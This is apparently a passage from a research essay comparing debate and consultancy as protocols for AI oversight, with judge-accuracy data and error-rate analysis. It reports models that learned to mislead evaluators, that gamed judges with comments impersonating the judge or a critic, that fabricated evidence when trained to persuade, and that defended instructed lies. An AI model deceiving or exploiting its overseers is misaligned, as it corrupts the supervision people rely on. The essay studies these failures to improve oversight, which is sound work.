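A later experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), does show how much each part of debate contributed on the reading questions. The advocate was a small Llama model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained to give realistic probabilities. The experimenters assigned the sides.

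| What the judge heard | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| Two separate consultancies, one for each answer, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together (double consultancy) | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seeing the two cases side by side raised the judge's accuracy by three points, which supports Khan. The opponents' replies to each other seem to have added little, since single-round debates, in which nobody could reply, gave equally accurate verdicts.

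In the second row, averaging two separate consultancies gives the right answer exactly when T is greater than F. So if a consultant had known in advance how the judge would react to each of these pairs of speeches, and had chosen the more persuasive side, p would have been 72%. For a protagonist with the same foresight about the debates, p would have been 77%. These are estimates for a small model from 2024, and either advocate could have been more honest with less foresight, as in Roger's first toy model. But they show how the same model and judge can have a different p under each protocol.

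### How strongly does a protocol reward the truth?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues turned the comparison of T and F into a benchmark. Their agent score difference is log T − log F, the extra reward an agent gets for arguing for the true answer instead of the false one. If T is 0.8 and F is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. In their model of how agents might respond, an agent that always takes the side with the higher reward would choose the truth every time in this example, while one that is only moderately sensitive to reward would choose it 57% of the time.

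They tested the measure on 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For these results they replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score, and their printed formula simplifies to twice the difference between T and F. The last column below uses that simplification to convert their scores.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | T − F |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, agent rewarded for agreeing | 1.24 | 62 points |
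| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy with questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

Debate rewarded correct answers most, but by only six to nine points more than a baseline that rewards the agent for agreeing with the judge. That baseline does well here because the judge could answer most of the arithmetic questions without help. On questions the judge gets wrong, the baseline would reward the wrong answer.

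Consultancy scored strikingly low, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that letting the judge question the agent made the judge easier to manipulate. That may be true, but the instructions also differed. Only the consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, which could have led them to lie more boldly than the agents in the other protocols.

An average can also mislead about p. Suppose that under one protocol, an advocate's reward is 0.30 higher for telling the truth than for lying on 90 questions and 0.10 lower on the other ten, while under a second it is 0.10 higher on all 100. The first protocol has the higher average, 0.26 against 0.10, but a fully trained advocate would be wrong on ten questions under the first and on none under the second. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst cases, because a single undetected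 lie could be catastrophic. The share of questions on which lying earns the higher reward would be just as useful, and they could calculate it from the same data.

These agents lied because a prompt told them to, and lies learned in training may look different. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied models that learned to mislead people during ordinary training, without anyone intending it. On a programming task, the models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed all the human evaluators' tests. Their code also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. Wen and colleagues warn that success at detecting deliberately induced deception does not reliably predict success at detecting this kind.

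### What training did to debaters and consultants

Arnesen and colleagues also trained their advocates to persuade the judge. The judge became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, a clear result on 433 questions. Training the consultants had no detectable effect on the judge's accuracy, although the judge sided with them about 50% of the time after training, up from 36%.

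Those figures allow a rough estimate of r and w. If accuracy was 68% both before and after training, the acceptance rate rose from 54% to 68% and the catch rate fell from 82% to 68%, so training raised the win rates for right and wrong answers by 14 points each. The final consultants still won more often with the right answer (68%) than with the wrong one (32%), so a consultant that could choose its side would have had good reason to be honest on most questions.

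After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. Almost everything the consultants quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters' success rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants seem to have learned what persuades one particular judge. If so, they don't fit Roger's first toy model, which assumes that the consultant can't predict the judge's quirks.

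*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for changing a listener's belief made much more use of misaligned strategies, such as fabricating evidence, especially when the listener was hard to persuade. A suspicious judge would catch more errors at first, but training against one might also lead the advocate to invent more convincing support for those errors.

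### Roger's three tests

None of these experiments let a trained advocate choose its side. In the 2024 forum discussion of the Gemini experiment, Roger proposed three that would:

- Train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it ever learns to argue for an answer it believes is wrong.
- Add a small bonus for being wrong, which he called "epsilon badness", to find out whether honesty survives a push in the other direction.
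- Skip the training. Have the model write, say, eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge finds most convincing.

No one appears to have run any of them exactly as he described, but several later experiments come close.

Even models that haven't been trained to persuade the judge adjust their choice of side to the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to pick a side on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. When the models were given a description of a judge whose views conflicted with their own, they often switched to the judge's side. Without a description, they rarely switched. The actual judge wasn't told to hold the described views, and the models persuaded that judge more often when they argued for what they believed. The experiment can't measure p because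 the questions had no right answers, but it shows that models don't always choose the side they believe.

#### Training a solver on a judge's votes

The closest experiment to the first test is the single-player baseline in the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The solver resembles a trained open consultant, though it could give any number as its answer instead of choosing between two. The debate version also trained a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost.

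The solver began slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 67%. Without a critic, its accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, its accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there. A solver trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%.

So p went up first and came down later. Solving the problem was presumably the easiest way to win votes until the solver found tricks that also worked for wrong answers. One trick was to insert comments into its solution that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In Roger's terms, F is not fixed, because the advocate can keep finding better ways to argue for wrong answers.

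The critic's presence made these tricks less useful, but other differences may also have contributed to the result. To keep the two-player training stable, the experimenters used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the lasting accuracy could therefore reflect slower training. The critics also needed strict limits of up to 150 words, because without a limit they won almost every time by overwhelming the judge with text. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in the same year, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

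#### A push towards wrong answers

With a bonus of ε for being wrong, an advocate would choose the right answer only when T exceeds F by more than ε. The second test would therefore show how many questions have a T only slightly higher than F.

Kenton and colleagues tried something milder, telling the solver in its prompt to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes revealed that it was doing so with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as before, and it became indistinguishable from an ordinary solver. This is encouraging, but the prompt changed only how the solver behaved at the start of training. Training never rewarded wrong answers, whereas Roger's bonus would.

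Reward can also override honest instructions, as it did with the critics. One prompt told the critic to put truth first and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a solution earned no reward. When the experimenters weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training because the judge accepted them.

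#### Picking the most convincing answer

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied both training and selection. In the main experiment, a small Qwen model answered grade-school arithmetic problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the results. Zhou made it answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20%.

| | Before training | After training |
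|---|---|---|
| Advocate accuracy (p) | 21% | 20% |
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Acceptance rate (r) | 96% | 96–97% |
| Catch rate (w) | 35% | 9% |

Here p barely changed, but the advocate's errors became much harder for the judge to catch. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after this training, so the advocate had learned more than the quirks of one judge. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge became no more likely to accept wrong answers.

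The same pattern appeared without training when Zhou generated several answers to coding and competition mathematics problems and kept the one the judge preferred. This resembles Roger's third test, except that Zhou did not ask for an equal number of arguments on each side. Roger thought the test somewhat unrealistic because it gives the advocate perfect knowledge of the judge. It also favours whichever side has the more variable arguments. If arguments for the right side score 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and arguments for the wrong side score −0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the best of eight will average about 1.6 for the right side and about 1.9 for the wrong side.

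Zhou remedied this by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the advocate's. The catch rate rose to 99%, from 28% under a prompt that only told the judge to recompute the answer. But the judge could solve about 93% of the problems the advocate got wrong, so it had been deferring to the advocate on problems it could solve itself. A judge that can't solve the problem would commit to a wrong answer and reject the advocate's answer when it was right.

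Zhou also proves that the share of answers the judge accepts can exceed the advocate's accuracy, p, by at most 1 − p. When the same model could reason first and was right on 84% of problems, the excess after training was only nine points, although the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers. If an advocate with 98% accuracy learned to get all its errors accepted, the excess would be at most two points.

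## What does a ranking of protocols mean when advocates are nearly always right?

Judge accuracy depends partly on how often the advocate is right, so two protocols can swap places in a ranking when the advocate improves, even if neither judge changes. For example, the invented consultancy judge from earlier accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones, while the invented debate judge accepts 88% and rejects 55%. Debate is more accurate at p = 0.50, and consultancy is more accurate at p = 0.98.

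### Where the order reverses

Replacing consultancy with debate loses seven more of every 100 right answers and catches 35 more of every 100 wrong ones. Averaged over all questions, the loss is 0.07p and the gain is 0.35(1 − p). They are equal when

p = (gap in w) / (gap in w + gap in r) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.07) = 0.833

Debate is more accurate below that point and consultancy above it.

| Advocate accuracy (p) | Always deferring | Consultancy | Debate |
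|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70.0% | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| 0.80 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| 0.833 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 0.90 | 90.0% | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| 0.98 | 98.0% | 93.5% | 87.3% |

The ranking can reverse as p changes only if each protocol is better on one of the two rates. If debate catches more errors without rejecting more right answers, it ranks higher at every p below 1. The three successful pairs in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues roughly fit this pattern.

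The formula can also be used to infer the trade-off behind a tie in accuracy. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the strongest judge was roughly as accurate under open debate as under open consultancy, on both the closed tasks and the image task. On the closed tasks, where p was 0.84, a tie means that debate's gain in the catch rate was about five times its loss in the acceptance rate. On the image task, where p was 0.71, the gain was only about two and a half times the loss. Both figures are rough because the ties were approximate, but they show that the same tie in accuracy can come from quite different trade-offs.

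Small errors in r move the crossover a long way. The order would reverse at p = 0.90 if the debate judge accepted 91% of right answers instead of 88%, and at p = 0.78 if it accepted 85%. The formula also assumes that r and w stay the same as the advocate improves, which they probably won't. If the remaining mistakes are harder to catch and both catch rates halve, the crossover drops from 0.83 to 0.71.

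### Deference beats both

By the time consultancy overtakes debate in the table, a judge who accepts everything is already ahead of both. Solved for p, the earlier condition for beating deference is

p < w / (w + 1 − r)

The limit is 0.80 for the consultancy judge and 0.82 for the debate judge. With these rates, debate is the most accurate of the three options up to p = 0.82 and deference is the most accurate above that, so consultancy is never the best option.

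A developer could do better than this consultancy judge by holding a debate on a random 42% of questions and accepting the advocate's answer on the rest. This would reject 5% of right answers, the same as consultancy, but catch 23% of wrong ones instead of 20%. At p = 0.98, consultancy outranks debate mainly because it comes closer to accepting every answer.

Consultancy would become the most accurate option for p between 0.78 and 0.91 if its judge accepted 98% of right answers instead of 95%.

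Good protocols can also be less accurate than deference. In the most successful programming pair tested by Elasky and colleagues, the debate judge accepted about 95% of right programs and caught 67% of wrong ones. At those rates, the judge would be less accurate than deference once the strong model solved more than about 93% of the problems. The strong model solved 74%.

Research on people working with AI shows a similar pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI.

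### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. That is reasonable when the judge makes a final choice between two answers, because rejecting the right answer means choosing the wrong one. It is less reasonable when the verdict decides whether someone runs a program or rewards a model.

Suppose rejecting a right answer costs 1, accepting a wrong one costs c, and correct verdicts cost nothing. Debate is then cheaper than consultancy when

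c > (gap in r / gap in w) × p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.98, the threshold is 0.2 × 49, or 9.8. The counts for 5,000 questions give the same figure. Debate rejects 343 more right answers than consultancy and accepts 35 fewer wrong ones, and 343 / 35 is 9.8.

| Cost of accepting a wrong answer (c) | Always deferring | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 325 | 633 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 1,038 |
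| 20 | 2,000 | 1,845 | 1,488 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 8,245 | 5,088 |

The table gives the total cost over the 5,000 questions. At c = 10, deferring has the lowest total, and debate's is slightly lower than consultancy's. Debate has the lowest total once c passes 10.7.

Even with c fixed, the ranking depends on p. If c stays at 20 and the advocate improves from 98% to 99.5%, the threshold for c rises to 39.8 and consultancy again ranks above debate. At c = 100, debate ranks above consultancy until the advocate is right 99.8% of the time. People will disagree about c, so researchers could publish the threshold and let readers compare it with their own value.

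### Four reasons to rank protocols

A developer choosing a protocol for today's model cares about accuracy and cost. People who rank protocols for other reasons need different numbers.

| What the ranking is for | Numbers needed | The invented judges at p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at today's error rate | p, r and w, plus c if the errors differ in cost | Consultancy ahead of debate, deference ahead of both |
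| Information gained from supervision | p, r and w, or the judge's stated probabilities | Debate ahead |
| Quality of the training signal | r and w for different answers to the same question, and how they change in training | Debate ahead if errors are random |
| Protection against the worst advocate | A lower limit on w that holds for every strategy | Unknown |

These different purposes partly explain Roger's disagreement with Kenton and colleagues. Roger wants open consultancy to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. For that purpose, protocols should be compared by p after training, and the judge's r and w matter only because they affect what the advocate learns.

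Kenton and colleagues care about the verdict as training feedback, so they need the individual values of r and w. By their standard, open consultancy could produce very accurate advocates on an easy set of questions and still be a poor way to correct the advocates' remaining errors.

### Information gained from supervision

Michael preferred even odds because they make differences in information easier to see. A judge who always defers provides no information at any odds, but the two invented judges provide some. At p = 0.50, there is one bit of uncertainty, of which the debate judge's verdict removes 0.159 bits on average and the consultancy judge's removes 0.039. At p = 0.98, there are only 0.14 bits of uncertainty, and the verdicts remove 0.015 and 0.004 bits on average. Debate provides about four times as much information as consultancy in both cases.

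This differs from the accuracy ranking, in which debate comes last at p = 0.98, because the result depends on what someone does with a rejection. An answer that the debate judge rejects has only an 8.6% chance of being wrong, so switching to the other answer would usually be a mistake. The answer is still worth checking, because that chance is more than four times the normal error rate. A reviewer who checked all 643 rejected answers would find 55 errors, compared with about 13 in a random sample of the same size. Judges who give probabilities can provide more information than a verdict alone, and a logarithmic score like the one used in the 2023 human debates is a better measure for them.

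### Quality of the training signal

Youden's J, or r + w − 1, is the natural first measure of a training signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a model trains on a checker that makes random errors. They studied a common method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If b is the share of wrong answers to a question, their model says that b changes at a rate proportional to

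−(J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers gradually die out. When J is zero, as it is for a judge who always defers, training has no direction. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments on Python problems, Rad and colleagues flipped rewards at random, and a small Qwen model did switch from improving to getting worse as J crossed zero.

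J is 0.15 for the consultancy judge and 0.43 for the debate judge. On a question where half the advocate's attempts are right, dividing J by σ gives 0.45 for consultancy and 0.91 for debate, so debate would train the advocate about twice as fast. In this model, noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result, so with enough training both judges would produce an advocate that is always right.

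That favorable conclusion is unreliable for several reasons. The first is that J in the formula compares right and wrong answers to the *same* question, while experiments usually measure r and w on different questions. Suppose a judge accepts every answer to easy questions and a random half of the answers to hard ones. If the advocate is always right on the easy questions and nearly always wrong on the hard ones, the judge will have an r near 1, a w of 0.5 and a J of about 0.5. Yet the advocate would learn nothing from the judge's verdicts, because the judge is equally likely to accept a right or wrong answer to any given question. To measure the J used in the formula, researchers would have to collect several answers to each question and see which ones the judge accepts.

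If every attempt at a question is wrong, even a perfect judge can't help, because there is no right answer to reinforce. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can't start from zero correct answers. A good judge may therefore not fix the mistakes a strong advocate makes consistently.

Judges also don't make errors at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a deliberately broken checker. When the checker rejected right answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and reached roughly its normal accuracy, but later than usual. When the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, the result depended on the word. If the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound working, and its progress stalled. If the word was "python",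 the model began writing code, making up the output and getting the answer wrong. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the accuracy as 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The "python" checker rarely accepted a wrong answer at the start because the model rarely used the word, so measuring w before training would have shown nothing alarming. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and conclude that whether the model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. They also describe a checker whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. A ranking of protocols by J could therefore go out of date during the training run it was meant to inform.

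It is also unclear whether J should weight the two errors equally. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning in the model, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A comparison by Rad and colleagues gives this some support. With J fixed at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. It scored 20.8 without noise.

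*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tried many combinations of the two error rates on programming tasks, with less clear results. The best reward was 0.896 when the checker rejected 50% of right programs and accepted 5% of wrong ones, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. But with rates of 50% and 15%, swapping them raised the best reward from 0.860 to 0.886. Most of these results come from single runs, and the paper does not draw a general preference for either kind of error from them. It also notes that swapping the rates changes the checker's accuracy unless right and wrong programs are equally common. The same dependence on p reverses the ranking of debate and consultancy.

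The extra harm from false acceptances looks modest when errors are random but can be enormous when the advocate can learn to exploit them. That favours protocols in which an opponent can point out a trick, although these experiments used unit tests, answer checkers and artificial noise, and didn't compare debate with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues similarly point out that their debaters had not started training on the judge's verdicts, whereas the theory behind debate predicts accurate supervision only after that training is finished.

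### Protection against the worst advocate

An advocate that wants to deceive the judge can choose which errors to make. If the debate judge's 55% catch rate is an average of 90% on ordinary slips and 0% on one obscure kind of error, a hostile advocate will use the obscure kind. Roger concedes in *Open consultancy* that his method and debate are both unsafe if an AI can cause a catastrophe with a few actions. Training would eventually discourage those actions, but perhaps too late.

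For this purpose, the useful guarantee is a limit on what *any* advocate can get accepted. Computer scientists have studied such guarantees since the 1980s as interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. A good interactive proof has two properties:

- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier accepts it with at most a small probability, whatever the prover does.
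- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts it with high probability.

Soundness is like a high catch rate, and completeness is like a high acceptance rate. But r and w are averages over a set of questions and one advocate's behaviour, while soundness has to hold for every false claim and every strategy. Neither soundness nor completeness depends on p, so a better advocate can't inflate them.

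Zhang and colleagues extended this idea to a person who reviews a language model's claim and may make mistakes. Their main example is a conference schedule. The model claims that the schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser breaks that claim into a complete list of requirements, such as "Lee's two sessions do not overlap". The organiser then picks requirements at random, checks each against fixed records, and rejects the schedule if any of them fails.

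Suppose the list has 100 requirements. If there is a conflict anywhere, a random check has at least a 1% chance of hitting it, so a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability q of at most 0.99. If the organiser performs each check correctly with probability of at least h, a false claim passes with probability of at most

1 − h(1 − q)

With h = 0.9, the limit is 0.991. These limits multiply from one check to the next, even if the model adapts its answers to what the organiser has already asked. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the organiser needs 332 passes in a row. Zhang and colleagues note that this far exceeds the 20 checks they assume a person has the patience for.

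More checks also give a good schedule more chances to fail. Zhang and colleagues prove that a true claim's probability of passing is at least the probability that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly every time. For 332 checks at 90% reliability, that guaranteed minimum is practically zero. An organiser whose error rate was only 1 in 1,000 would need 299 checks, and the minimum would be only 74% even if the model always answered adequately.

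The method does much better when each check is more likely to expose an error. To check a claimed product of two large matrices, a reviewer can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results match. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume a person does each test correctly about 99% of the time. Five tests then limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and guarantee that a right one passes at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication by hand would be exact in principle, but they assume the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% limit on false acceptance. The advantage depends on these assumptions. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, its limit would fall to 3.4%, about the same as for the five tests.

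The guarantees depend on demanding conditions. The claim must be definitely true or false and must stay fixed during the review. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. The person must be reliable even when the model presents accurate records in a confusing way, so an average success rate from ordinary reviews isn't enough. The guarantee for true claims also requires the model to have a known probability of answering reasonable questions adequately. If the records are wrong, or the list of requirements doesn't capture what the organiser meant by a conflict, the guarantees apply to the wrong claim.

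The soundness limit applies to one review. A hostile model that submitted 20 false claims, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, would get at least one accepted 64% of the time if the reviews were independent. This illustrates Roger's worry about a few catastrophic actions.

Theorists have proved guarantees against dishonest debaters too. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, those analyses treat the occasional human judgment as the definition of a correct answer, so the human can't be mistaken. Neither kind of proof applies to the free-form arguments in the experiments on open debate and open consultancy, and nobody can yet say which of the two protocols is safer against the worst advocate.

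Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers. These were ordinary conversations, without the checks that the proofs require. They resembled open consultancy, except that the answering model could change its answer. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the original answer.

| Model answering, model questioning | Questions | p | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
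|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 76% | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 77% | 54% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | 96% | 57% | 3 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 19% | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 73% | 37% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made only eight mistakes on GPQA, so its row gives almost no evidence about catching errors. Haiku did well on GPQA, but on Humanity's Last Exam it accepted wrong answers at a slightly higher rate than right ones. That difference could be due to chance. If it were real, J would be negative, and training on Haiku's verdicts would make the answers worse.

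In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these lies, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model and should keep its defence convincing. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's sincere mistakes (15%), but those were on questions Sonnet found hard, while the lies covered all 198 questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried only two ways of instructing a model to lie, and a model trained to deceive Haiku might lie more effectively.
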